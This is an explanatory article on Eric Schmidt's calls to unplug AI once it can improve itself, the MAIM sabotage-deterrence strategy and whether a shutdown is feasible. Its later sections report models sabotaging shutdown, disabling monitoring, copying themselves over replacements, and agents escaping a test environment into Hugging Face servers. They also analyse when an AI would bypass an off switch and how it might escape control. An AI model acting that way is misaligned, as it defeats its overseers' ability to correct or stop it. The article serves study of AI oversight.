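# Eric Schmidt's proposal to unplug AI once it self-improves

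## What Schmidt proposed in 2024

Eric Schmidt is an American technology executive who has argued in talks and interviews that people should be ready to switch AI systems off once those systems can improve themselves. He also wants AI to be built, and wants the United States to build it first. He was Google's chief executive and chairman from 2001 to 2011, then executive chairman and later technical adviser at its parent company, Alphabet, until 2020, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Eric Schmidt*. He later chaired the US National Security Commission on AI, and in 2021 he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Caltech describes as a nonprofit for strengthening America's long-term competitiveness in AI. He also wrote two books on AI with former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the second of which was *Genesis* (2024).

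A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions, such as running software, with little supervision. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or its successors, and the improved system then does the next round. For example, a model might write better training software, which engineers use to train a second model that writes even better software. Ability could climb very steeply if each round speeds up the next, but it levels off if each round yields less than the last. People disagree about how much humans can direct the process before it no longer counts as recursive self-improvement.

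Schmidt's own definition is looser. He told a Harvard audience late in 2025 that recursive self-improvement is "when it's learning on its own", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). In one of his 2024 interviews, he described agents that would read all of chemistry, form hypotheses, run laboratory tests and add the results to what they know. Such an agent learns on its own in the ordinary sense, but it need not get any better at building AI, so it is hard to tell whether his warning covers it.

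### Three statements

Schmidt gave the bluntest version of his proposal in a talk at Harvard, "Our AI Future: Hopes and Hurdles Ahead". The talk probably came before the two interviews discussed below, and it may date from late 2023 rather than 2024. Nikola, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, transcribed the relevant passage, with some cuts, from about an hour and eleven minutes into the recording.

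Schmidt said he would "parrot" a speech by "Sam" at OpenAI, presumably its chief executive, Sam Altman. In the speech's scenario, developers reach artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) within a few years. Some years later, computers begin talking to one another, probably in a language people cannot understand, and their collective superintelligence rises very rapidly. Schmidt responded, "We're going to unplug them all."

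He then gave an example of what could go wrong. Someone tells a computer to learn everything, try hard and start at once. It learns French, science and politics, then learns that it runs on electricity. It decides that it needs more, so it hacks into a hospital and takes the hospital's supply. Schmidt introduced this as what an "evil person" would do, but the order in his story contains no malice. The harm comes from giving an open-ended goal to a computer that can take whatever helps it reach that goal. The computer gains knowledge and power but never redesigns itself. The example therefore supports a worry about capable agents with unlimited goals, but it applies to self-improvement only on the assumption that this is how an agent would become so capable.

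Schmidt also said that most people in the industry who had thought about the matter expected "a very serious regulatory response" once recursive self-improvement begins, and that this made sense to him. This forecast about governments rests on opinion inside the companies. It also has the response starting after the process does, which is awkward because he had just described the process as very fast.

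Schmidt's second statement came in *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, an interview with Nathan Gardels for the magazine Noema. It appeared on 21 May 2024, according to a blog's reprint, *Former Google CEO Schmidt On The Ever-Increasing Tempo Of AI* (2024). Here Schmidt described a different trigger. He expected millions of agents to exist and at some point start combining on new problems. Some people believe, he said, that the agents will develop their own language, and from then on nobody will be able to follow their work. Schmidt wondered how to respond: "Pull the plug? Literally unplug the computer?" He called it "the limit" when agents act in ways that people do not understand.

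Schmidt did not mention self-improvement in that passage. He raised it much later, when the conversation had moved to China, as part of a "long-term threat" in which a model runs by itself and keeps getting smarter. He grouped it with agent-to-agent interaction and said that either would bring threats too poorly understood to discuss with anybody yet. Unreadable communication and self-improvement can easily occur separately. Two agents might settle on an unreadable shorthand for booking meetings, while a laboratory's model might design its own successor in plain English, with engineers reading every line. The Noema version of Schmidt's proposal would require unplugging only in the first case, and his December 2024 version only in the second.

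Gardels pressed him on how and when anyone would pull the plug, and on whether regulation would have to come earlier. Schmidt did not describe a procedure. He pointed to the institutes that Western governments had set up to measure new models, and to the fear of lawsuits that keeps "well-run Western companies" careful. Over the rest of the interview he offered some safeguards of his own:

- **AI checking AI.** The developers of a new model can put all their old questions to it, but they cannot think to ask about something it has discovered that they have never heard of. Schmidt concluded that only another AI could do the policing, and he wanted private companies to act as the verifiers.
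- **A "no-surprise rule" with China.** Each country would tell the other before training something completely new at the frontier, much as nuclear powers track and acknowledge missile launches so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack.
- **Guarded sites.** He suspected that the United States and China would each end up with a few extremely powerful computers capable of "autonomous invention", housed on army bases behind barbed wire and machine guns.

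The last of these seems inconsistent with unplugging. A computer that invents things without human help is close to what he had warned about, but here he expected governments to keep it running under guard.

The question marks in Noema may not reflect how Schmidt spoke, because the magazine edited the interview for clarity and brevity. In September 2026 Dnevnik.ba, a Croatian-language news site in Bosnia and Herzegovina, ran a story, *Bivši šef Google* (2026), that gave similar remarks as though Schmidt had just made them. It cited the Times of India and gave no date or venue for the remarks. They closely match the 2024 interview, including the growing context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), the agent that studies chemistry, the thousand-step recipes within five years, and the private language. The one clear difference is that Schmidt, in translation, answers his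 own question by saying that people should switch the AI off. The story most likely recycled the 2024 conversation, perhaps from a recording rather than the printed text. If so, he may have been firmer in speech than in print, and his five-year forecast runs to 2029, not to 2031 as a reader of the 2026 story would suppose.

Schmidt made his best-known statement on 15 December 2024 to George Stephanopoulos, the host of the American television programme *This Week*. According to ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 12-15-24* (2024), Stephanopoulos quoted a line from *Genesis* about machines that will soon find their own objectives. Schmidt replied that developers go from agents to more powerful goals, and eventually someone tells the computer to "learn everything and do everything", which he called "a dangerous point". This is nearly the same sequence as in the hospital story, though he did not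 mention the hospital on television. He then made the remark that newspapers picked up, that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it".

Stephanopoulos asked whether that kind of system could counter an attempt to unplug it. "Well, in theory," Schmidt replied, "we better have somebody with the hand on the plug metaphorically". He then moved on to the benefits, saying that everyone would have "a polymath in your pocket". He did not say whether the system could resist, a technical question with its own body of evidence.

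The press made the remark sound more definite than it was. Confino (2024), in Fortune's *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, wrote that AI might need a "kill switch", a term Schmidt did not use in the interview. Quartz quoted the line about the plug without the word "metaphorically". ABC News itself gave the clip a headline on a different subject, *Chinese AI technology has caught up at a ‘remarkable’ speed* (2024).

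In chronological order, Schmidt's wording goes from a flat prediction (we are going to unplug them), to a question (pull the plug?), to advice to think about it. He got more cautious about the action as he got more specific about self-improvement. This shift may mean little, because the date of the Harvard talk is uncertain, the Noema text was edited, and he was speaking off the cuff on television. But the December sentence, from ABC, is the one he is known for, and it is the weakest of the three. It also sets an earlier trigger. At Harvard he described regulators responding when self-improvement begins, while on ABC he said people should start thinking about it when a system *can* self-improve, which might be some time before it does.

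Schmidt was fairly consistent, at least in principle, that technologists should not be the only ones making the decisions. He told Stephanopoulos that Kissinger had felt strongly that the future of this technology "should not be left to people like me". Schmidt wanted a consensus on guardrails, which he said would come over time. He said governments were not yet doing what they needed to do, but would "because they'll have to". Stephanopoulos asked which three things he would order to control AI if he were emperor of the world for an hour. Schmidt named two, and neither was unplugging it. The first was to make sure that the West wins, with more money, hardware and people. The second was to identify the worst possible cases and build a second AI system to watch the first, since "humans will not be able to police AI".

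### The argument

Schmidt never set his reasoning out in steps. Put together from the three statements, it runs roughly like this:

1. Developers are building agents with wider and wider goals, and someone will eventually tell a system to learn everything and do everything.
2. A system that can improve itself will gain ability faster than people can follow, and they will stop understanding what it does.
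3. A very able system with an open-ended goal may do serious harm that nobody ordered, as in the hospital story.
4. Short of switching it off, people may have no dependable way to prevent that harm.
5. People will still be able to switch it off when the time comes.
6. The harm avoided may be worth more than the benefits lost.

**Conclusion:** When a system can improve itself, people should seriously consider unplugging it.

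The first three premises are close to Schmidt's own words. He never states the other three, but the conclusion does not follow without something like them. His own proposals weaken premise 4, because if one AI system can reliably police another, there is less need to unplug it. He would presumably reply that the second system is there to tell people when to unplug the first. That is coherent, but people would then be relying on a second system that they cannot fully check either. Stephanopoulos challenged premise 5. Someone who expects cures and cheap energy from such a system would dispute premise 6, and Schmidt himself expects a great deal from it.

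These gaps matter more if Schmidt's conclusion is read strongly. "We're going to unplug them all" follows only if all six premises are close to true. "Seriously think about unplugging it" requires only that premises 4 and 6 be live possibilities, which seems hard to deny. But the weaker version also requires very little of companies. A company that held a meeting about unplugging its system and then decided to keep it running would have followed the advice Schmidt gave on ABC.

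### What Schmidt left open

Anyone who wanted to turn the advice into a rule would have to settle at least five things.

- **What gets switched off?** It was "them all" at Harvard, "the computer" in Noema and "it" on ABC. That could mean halting one training run, shutting down every running copy of a model, or cutting power to a data centre. None of these deletes the weights, and someone with a copy could start the system again elsewhere.
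- **Who does it?** Schmidt said "we" and "somebody". His forecast of a regulatory response suggests governments and his remarks about Kissinger suggest a wider circle, but the people who can physically stop a system today are mostly employees of the company that runs it.
- **On what evidence?** He told Gardels that there would be no single day of realisation, because capabilities build up month by month. A threshold that nobody can see being crossed is a poor signal for a drastic act. He also gave Stephanopoulos a discouraging answer on a nearby point: if a company skipped its safety tests, "we'll discover it after it occurs".
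- **For how long?** In none of the three statements did he say what would have to be true before anyone plugged the system back in. A pause of a week to inspect a model and a permanent ban are very different proposals, and his words fit both.
- **One company, or all of them?** The Harvard version covers everyone, and would need something like a treaty. The no-surprise rule is much weaker, since it obliges each side only to announce what it is training. On ABC he spoke of a single system, and in the same interview he called it crucial that America win the race. A company that stopped alone would hand its lead to whoever carried on, and by then Schmidt thought that Chinese developers had caught up.

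## Unplugging AI while racing to build it, 2025 to early 2026

On ABC, Schmidt had called for someone to be ready to unplug AI and for the West to win the AI race, but he had not explained how anyone could stop at the right moment and still win. Three months later, he addressed part of this problem in a paper with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes how the United States should prepare for superintelligence, defined there as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

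### Deterrence by sabotage

The paper's term for self-improvement is "intelligence recursion", which means AI research done entirely by AI. This is narrower than Schmidt's "learning on its own", and it excludes the AI-assisted research people do today. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Its owner makes 10,000 copies and runs them around the clock. Even if this made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

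A country that started such a process might lose control of it, or might keep control and gain power over every other country. Its rivals would have reason to fear both outcomes, so they would probably try to stop the project before it finished. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rivals could escalate step by step:

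1. Spies find out what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training, for instance by tampering with the data, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling system or the power plants that supply it.
4. Armed forces attack the data centre itself, though Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this would be necessary.

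A government that expects this treatment has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI projects fairly easy to sabotage, so they think MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' situation. They want to make that situation more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities and clarifying which projects would provoke an attack. They also mention "joint off-switches", which come closest to Schmidt's proposal to unplug AI, except that more than one country would control them.

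The paper rejects a voluntary halt at a danger threshold because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and neither side could check that the other had stopped. This is awkward for Schmidt, who had recommended roughly that kind of halt on ABC. He could reply that a halt under threat of sabotage is a different proposal from a voluntary one. That seems fair, but under MAIM a foreign intelligence service may be the one that unplugs the AI.

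Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose a "Manhattan Project" for AI, a government crash programme modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb. A commission that advises Congress on China had recommended one. They argue that the project would gather chips and researchers at a site that satellites could see and missiles could hit, with the declared aim of a lasting American monopoly. This would give China every reason to attack before the project succeeded, bringing on the conflict that the project was meant to make unnecessary.

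The paper, however, favours slow recursive self-improvement under human supervision over a ban. Under such conditions, it would allow the process that Schmidt had named as the moment to think about unplugging AI.

### Would the threat work?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed MAIM for the research organisation RAND as an analogue of mutual assured destruction. The analogy is weakest on timing. A nuclear power can wait because it can still retaliate after an attack, but a country relying on MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds. If it waits too long, it may have nothing left to threaten with. This encourages countries to act early on poor evidence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars.

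A second group of objections concerns what rivals can see. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to frontier AI development, published *Refining MAIM* (2025), a single-author essay on the conditions deterrence would have to meet. It starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium, with airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary. Both that plan and MAIM assume that outsiders can detect a certain level of progress and interrupt it in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Schmidt and his co-authors acknowledge.

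Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether either country could get decisively ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. If they are right, neither side has much reason to sabotage the other. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that automating AI research could speed it up so much that a lead of months would become overwhelming, perhaps soon after the automation began.

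This answers Wildeford and Delaney if recursion is that fast, which nobody has shown. But such speed would make the problem of observation worse, because a rival would have very little time to notice, decide and act before the project gained a decisive lead. MAIM works best when self-improvement is powerful enough to frighten rivals and slow enough for them to detect and stop, and it isn't obvious that self-improvement in a real project would be both.

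### The TED list

Schmidt described a longer list of reasons to unplug in a TED talk recorded on 11 April 2025, *The AI Revolution Is Underhyped* (2025). The format was an interview with the technologist Bilawal Sidhu. According to a transcript, Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, Schmidt first repeated his worry about agents that invent a private language, and said the correct answer was to unplug them. He then gave three further points at which "the industry", as he put it, believes you would want to do so:

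- **Self-improvement.** The system improves itself recursively, "which you can't control".
- **Weapons.** The system has direct access to them.
- **Copying.** The system copies itself elsewhere or reproduces without permission.

He said there were others but did not name them. He credited the list to the industry, though he gave no sign in the talk that he disagreed with it.

The phrase "which you can't control" could mean that recursive self-improvement is always uncontrollable, or that only the uncontrollable kind should lead to unplugging. Schmidt then described the computer as "off learning" without people knowing what it learns. That description and the paper he had just published both fit the second reading slightly better. If that is what he meant, he had moved the threshold since December from a system that *can* improve itself to one whose improvement people can no longer supervise.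 A company could then let its system keep improving itself for as long as the company believed it was still in control.

The other two are easier to recognise. People decide whether to connect a system to weapons, so they can refuse, and Schmidt cited a US military rule on human control as a line that nobody should cross. An unauthorised copy is a definite event, but people can react only after it has happened.

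Sidhu brought up a talk at the same conference by Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. Bengio wanted AI companies to halt work on autonomous agents. Schmidt called his concerns "very legitimate" but rejected a halt, saying that stopping things "in a globally competitive market doesn't really work". He wanted guardrails, including a way to observe what agents do and trace where their outputs come from.

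Unplugging AI would also mean stopping something in a globally competitive market, which is a difficulty for Schmidt. He could say that Bengio's halt would begin at once and cover a whole class of useful products, while his own would apply only to a few dangerous systems. A narrow halt would cost less, at least at first. But a system that can improve itself may be the most valuable thing its owner has ever built, and if so, halting it would be very expensive.

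Schmidt's own story of a race shows how much ground a developer could lose by unplugging its AI. Two rivals are heading for superintelligence, and one is six months behind. Schmidt said the slope of improvement is what matters, even though six months sounds close. In his story, a company with 1,000 programmers is creating a million AI programmers, and its slope steepens as it nears superintelligence. As an invented example, suppose each rival advances one unit a month, so the leader is six units ahead. If AI programmers double only the leader's pace, the gap grows to twelve units after six months.

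The rival, whom Schmidt called "Mr. Evil", then tries to steal the code, plant human spies and tamper with the leader's model. When that fails, he bombs the data centre. Schmidt said that people were already having such conversations, and that the world probably had five years to prepare. He told the story again in Washington in June, as Fortune (2025) reported. The rival's steps are nearly the same as those in MAIM, but at TED Schmidt presented them as a route to catastrophe, while in the paper the threat of them is supposed to keep the peace. The threat could keep the peace and still risk catastrophe, as it did with nuclear weapons.

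### The case for speed

Two days before the TED recording, Schmidt testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. "We are in a race, and we must win," he wrote in the *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025). He thought America still led in foundational research, but that its lead was fragile and China was "out-organizing us as a nation". He asked for a technology council in the White House and much more power generation and transmission, with fusion as a national priority. He did not propose unplugging AI, though he mentioned its risks and asked for dialogue with China on some of them.

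Schmidt noted that developers were discussing data centres that would each draw between one and ten gigawatts, while a typical nuclear plant produces about one. In his spoken testimony, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025), he said the country needed another 90 gigawatts, about as much as all its nuclear plants supply. Futurism's *Power Hungry* quotes him as saying 29 gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030, a total of 96 if the 67 doesn't include the 29. At TED he called 90 gigawatts "one calculation" and said America was building no nuclear plants. He also expected software to use up any efficiency gains from new hardware.

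Schmidt relied on competition with China to argue that the country should hurry, since the shortage alone does not show this. "We need to get there first," he told the committee, because nobody knows what a superintelligent adversary would be like. This is hard to reconcile with the paper he had published a month before, because a country that sets out to reach superintelligence first gives its rivals the motive for sabotage that the paper describes. Schmidt asked for a broad build-out led by private companies rather than one secret government project, but that difference might not reassure a Chinese planner very much.

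Schmidt's written testimony to Congress contains a sharper conflict. He wrote that "the real magic" would come when systems could train themselves on data they had generated, through "recursive self-learning, relying only on electricity to advance". He expected this first in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check its own answers, and he imagined AI improving code without human intervention. In the same week, he presented machines learning by themselves as both the great prize of AI and a reason to switch it off. These positions are consistent only if the danger depends on whether people supervise the learning, and he does not explain in the testimony how people would supervise a process that runs without them.

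By March 2026 Schmidt sounded less interested in stopping AI. In an interview at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, he said that no government or company could stop AI progress, and that he was "not suggesting slowing anything down". He also thought rivals might not agree on limits until after a disaster. Taken literally, his claim that nobody could stop AI progress contradicts MAIM, which depends on governments being able to stop one another's projects. He may have meant only that nobody can stop the whole field, in which case a government could still stop one data centre. His remark about a disaster is a bigger problem for his proposal, because unplugging a system at a threshold is meant to prevent harm before it happens.

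### Schmidt's financial interests

Schmidt also has money in the industry he wants to speed up. He has an interest in a data centre company that stands to gain from the kind of power supply he asked Congress for. He also invested in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2021, when it was worth $461 million. Bloomberg put his stake at about 1% in October 2026, in a story The Straits Times ran as *Eric Schmidt's Anthropic stake set for huge windfall* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said he had invested tens of millions of dollars, and it was unclear whether he had since sold any of his stake. According to the story, he has also invested in the AI companies Mistral AI, Reflection AI and World Labs.

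Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. A full 1% stake would have been worth about $15 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation in AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), or about $13 billion at the closing value in Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026). Bloomberg had estimated the rest of Schmidt's fortune at $57.5 billion. In an interview that October, summarised in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), he said AI was not a bubble and praised Anthropic's revenue growth.

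Schmidt's financial interests are a reason to check his arguments about China and electricity against the views of people who have no stake, particularly when he says that slowing down is impossible, but they don't refute those arguments. They also make his warnings slightly more credible, because he already owned the Anthropic shares when he proposed unplugging AI, and a serious shutdown could cost him billions.

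### Do the positions fit?

The most charitable reading is that Schmidt wants a fast race with a stopping point that everyone agrees on in advance. America would build the power plants and stay ahead, and all sides would stop when a system began to improve itself beyond anyone's supervision. These goals are compatible, but the incentive to continue is greatest at the stopping point, because one more step might decide the race.

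In this invented example, two developers reach the threshold at the same time, and each must choose whether to stop or continue without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a developer, and the second row subtracts 2 for anyone who continues.

| | Both stop | One continues alone | Both continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 each | 4 for the one that continues, 0 for the other | 1 each |
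| Penalty of 2 | 3 each | 2 for the one that continues, 0 for the other | −1 each |

Without a penalty, a developer does better by continuing whatever the other does. Continuing gives a payoff of 4 rather than 3 if the other stops, and 1 rather than 0 if the other continues. So both continue and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both stopped. Advice to "seriously think about unplugging" doesn't change these payoffs.

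With the penalty, stopping is always better, by 3 to 2 if the other stops and by 0 to −1 if the other continues. Deterrence or a verified agreement would have to produce this result. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, provided the developers expect it. If cheats are caught only half the time, the penalty must be more than 2. This is why the objections about observation matter. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't detect a better algorithm. Schmidt gave an example of this difficulty when he told the TED audience that the Chinese company DeepSeek had got around limits on chips with more efficient algorithms.

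*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further by claiming that MAIM does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. This seems too strong as a general claim, because both players stopping is a Nash equilibrium in the second row of the table. The post is more persuasive on the risk of miscalculation, since real governments would have to guess the numbers.

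They might easily guess too low. Suppose that continuing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, because self-improvement turns a small lead into a permanent one. With a penalty of 2, continuing alone is still worth 8, compared with 3 for stopping. Only a penalty of more than 7 would make stopping the better choice. The faster Schmidt expects self-improvement to be, the more force or verification his stopping point needs.

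His fears about losing control have the opposite effect. Suppose the first row of the table also included a 20% chance, if anyone continues, of a disaster that costs both developers 10 and wipes out any gains. Continuing alone would then be worth 1.2 on average, so a developer that trusts the other to stop would stop too. But a developer that expects the other to continue would face the danger anyway, and would do slightly better by continuing as well, averaging −1.2 rather than −2. Two developers who both believed in the danger would mainly need a reliable way to check on each other, and would not need the threat of sabotage.

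## Whether a self-improving system could be switched off

Suppose two rival developers agreed to stop at the threshold and could check on each other. They would still need a way to do it. Schmidt's "hand on the plug" sounds like a single action, but a lasting shutdown takes at least five steps:

1. Someone notices that the system has reached the threshold.
2. Someone with authority orders a shutdown, and the people who run the computers obey.
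3. They find the computers running the system and stop them.
4. They secure every copy of the weights.
5. Nobody restarts the work, there or anywhere else.

The difficulty depends mostly on where the system is.

| | Training run in one data centre | Model running in many data centres | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a stop? | The developer or its government | The developer or its government | Nobody, for all users at once |
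| What has to stop? | One site | Many sites, usually under one company's control | Any computer that can run the model |
| Where are the copies? | A few saved versions | At each site, plus backups | Anywhere |
| Who could restart it? | The developer, or a thief | The developer, or a thief | Anyone with enough chips |

A single training run comes closest to Schmidt's computer with a plug, but engineers save the weights at intervals, so cutting the power would destroy only the progress made since the last save. With public weights, the third and fourth steps are close to hopeless. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

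The first step can fail even at a company that is testing for danger. OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its agents had left a test environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, five days before OpenAI traced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had had earlier hints. An intrusion leaves traces on somebody else's computers, but a model getting better at AI research inside its own developer's data centre might give outsiders nothing to detect.

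### Why a system might let people stop it

A goal that an AI can't achieve while it is off is enough reason for it to resist shutdown, even if it has no survival instinct. Some people disagree, saying that a machine would have no reason to resist unless someone programmed it to protect itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tested the two views with a small mathematical model.

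In the model, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person in charge. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot waits, a person who judges correctly will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the person has information that it lacks. A switch pressed at random would not provide this benefit, since it would not depend on whether the action was good.

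Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, and the person wrongly stops it one time in ten. Waiting for the person's decision is worth 9 on average and acting is worth 10, so the robot bypasses the switch for the person's own good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch.

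Between these cases, the robot tolerates fewer human mistakes as it becomes more confident. In the next table, the payoffs are still +10 and −20, and the person is assumed to misjudge good and bad actions equally often.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, if the person is never wrong | Error rate above which waiting stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
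| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

(In the first row, a robot facing a worse judge than that would switch itself off, since acting still has a negative value.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for a robot whose beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C), where μ is its average estimate of that value and σ² measures its uncertainty. E[π′] measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the result is negative, the robot prefers to act or switch itself off without asking.

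This is especially worrying in Schmidt's case, because a system that kept improving itself might become more confident in its plans while people became worse at judging them. Both changes would weaken its reason to wait, so a system that accepted an off switch at first might later stop accepting it. But it might also get better at recognising what it doesn't know about people, which would strengthen that reason.

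The model's largest assumption is that the robot wants what is good for the person. A system with a different goal would not have the same reason to wait for the person's decision. The model also covers only one decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information. If it had another source, a robot might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. Designers also can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this a fine balance. A machine can therefore have a good reason to accept shutdown, but experiments are needed to find out whether any real machine does.

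Experiments so far have had mixed results. *“We’ll just unplug it” isn’t a plan* (Komando, 2026), written for a general audience, describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged its own shutdown despite instructions to allow it, while models from Google, Anthropic and xAI complied. OpenAI's older o1 model sometimes tried to disable its monitoring.

In about 2% of another set of tests, o1 tried to overwrite a planned replacement with a copy of itself. The testers had designed these situations to put the model under pressure, and trying to copy itself is much easier than succeeding. To survive outside the developer's systems, the model would need to get a very large file past the developer's security, find enough chips to run on and avoid attracting attention.

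### Can people reach the plug?

Karel Driesen replied to Schmidt's "We're going to unplug them all" by listing the assumptions behind it. Someone must be able to reach every computer involved. Before self-improvement starts, the people doing the unplugging need a communication network that the AI cannot access. Otherwise the AI might block the order or impersonate the people who give it. They must also have reliable information about a system that may be hiding its abilities, and use it to agree that the time has come. Then they have to go through with it, even if hospitals and banks depend on the same machines.

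This seems right as a reply to "them all", but it is weaker against a narrower plan. A few technicians beside one data centre's power supply wouldn't need worldwide agreement and could take the order in person, though someone would have to arrange even that in advance.

Long before Schmidt spoke, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, suggested that switching off an advanced AI "may be no easier than, say, beating AlphaGo at Go". AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The comparison fits a system that can anticipate a shutdown and has ways to respond. A system with no connection outside its own building would have far fewer ways to do so.

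The best argument on Schmidt's side is that a data centre that needs a nuclear plant's worth of electricity is hard to hide and easy to cut off. It also needs advanced chips, which come from only a few dozen factories, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025).

Barnett and colleagues work at MIRI, which wants a halt, so they might be expected to make one look practical. Their assessment is fairly discouraging. They listed measures that a halt might require, graded how ready the technology was for each, and judged which measures five different plans would need. MAIM was one of the plans. The grades are the authors' preliminary estimates and cover technology, not whether governments would agree:

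- **High readiness:** tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, and monitoring or restricting what they do.
- **Medium readiness:** securing model weights, and defining the level of capability that should trigger a response.
- **Low readiness:** chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their use, and controls on consumer computers.

Schmidt's threshold therefore falls in the middle group, which still needs a lot of work. One of the five plans, "Last-minute Wake-up", is close to his proposal. Under this plan, governments do little until AI is very advanced and has caused substantial harm, then carry out an emergency shutdown and start monitoring chips worldwide. Barnett and colleagues warn that the equipment and tracking for this must exist before the emergency, or a halt will be difficult even if everyone wants one.

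They think AI confined to data centres would be fairly straightforward to shut down, but they are unsure that anyone could shut it down once it had spread widely across personal computers. Schmidt's proposal is therefore more workable than its critics sometimes suggest, provided that people act early.

Whether a shutdown would work also depends on its purpose. Running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it did, so closing the largest sites could leave copies running elsewhere. It would probably still slow self-improvement a great deal, because the experiments needed to improve AI also take chips. The closures would slow it less if better algorithms made the same research possible on fewer chips, which is why Barnett and colleagues think some plans would have to restrict research as well.

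### If copies have already spread

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered a worst case in which a dangerous AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens the survival of the US government and people's well-being on a huge scale. Vermeer chose three responses that could work globally and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice, and examined the conditions under which each would succeed.

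The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that electromagnetic pulses damage electronics below. Each explosion would produce strong pulses over a fairly small area, so Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside, so nobody can know the effect without trying it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The pulses might also damage people's ability to fight back more than they damage the AI.

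Shutting down the internet could keep copies of the AI from spreading or working together, but engineers built the internet to survive the loss of many parts. It has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks the most manageable target may be the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, since American organisations run nine of its twelve central operations. But that system exists for people's convenience, and a capable AI might use the numbers directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it and coordinate that work without the internet, so Driesen's separate communication network would be essential.

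The last response is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs or to find and delete it. This resembles Schmidt's idea of using AI to police AI, though his second system was supposed to watch the first rather than fight it. Vermeer considers this the most promising of the three responses but highly speculative. If humans kept tight control of the new program, it might lose to an opponent without such limits, but removing the limits might create a second rogue AI. The new program would have an important advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to use whatever chips it could find.

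Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together beforehand and concentrate on prevention. The study doesn't rule out unplugging, because it deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. Vermeer says these would probably be better wherever authorities can identify the target.

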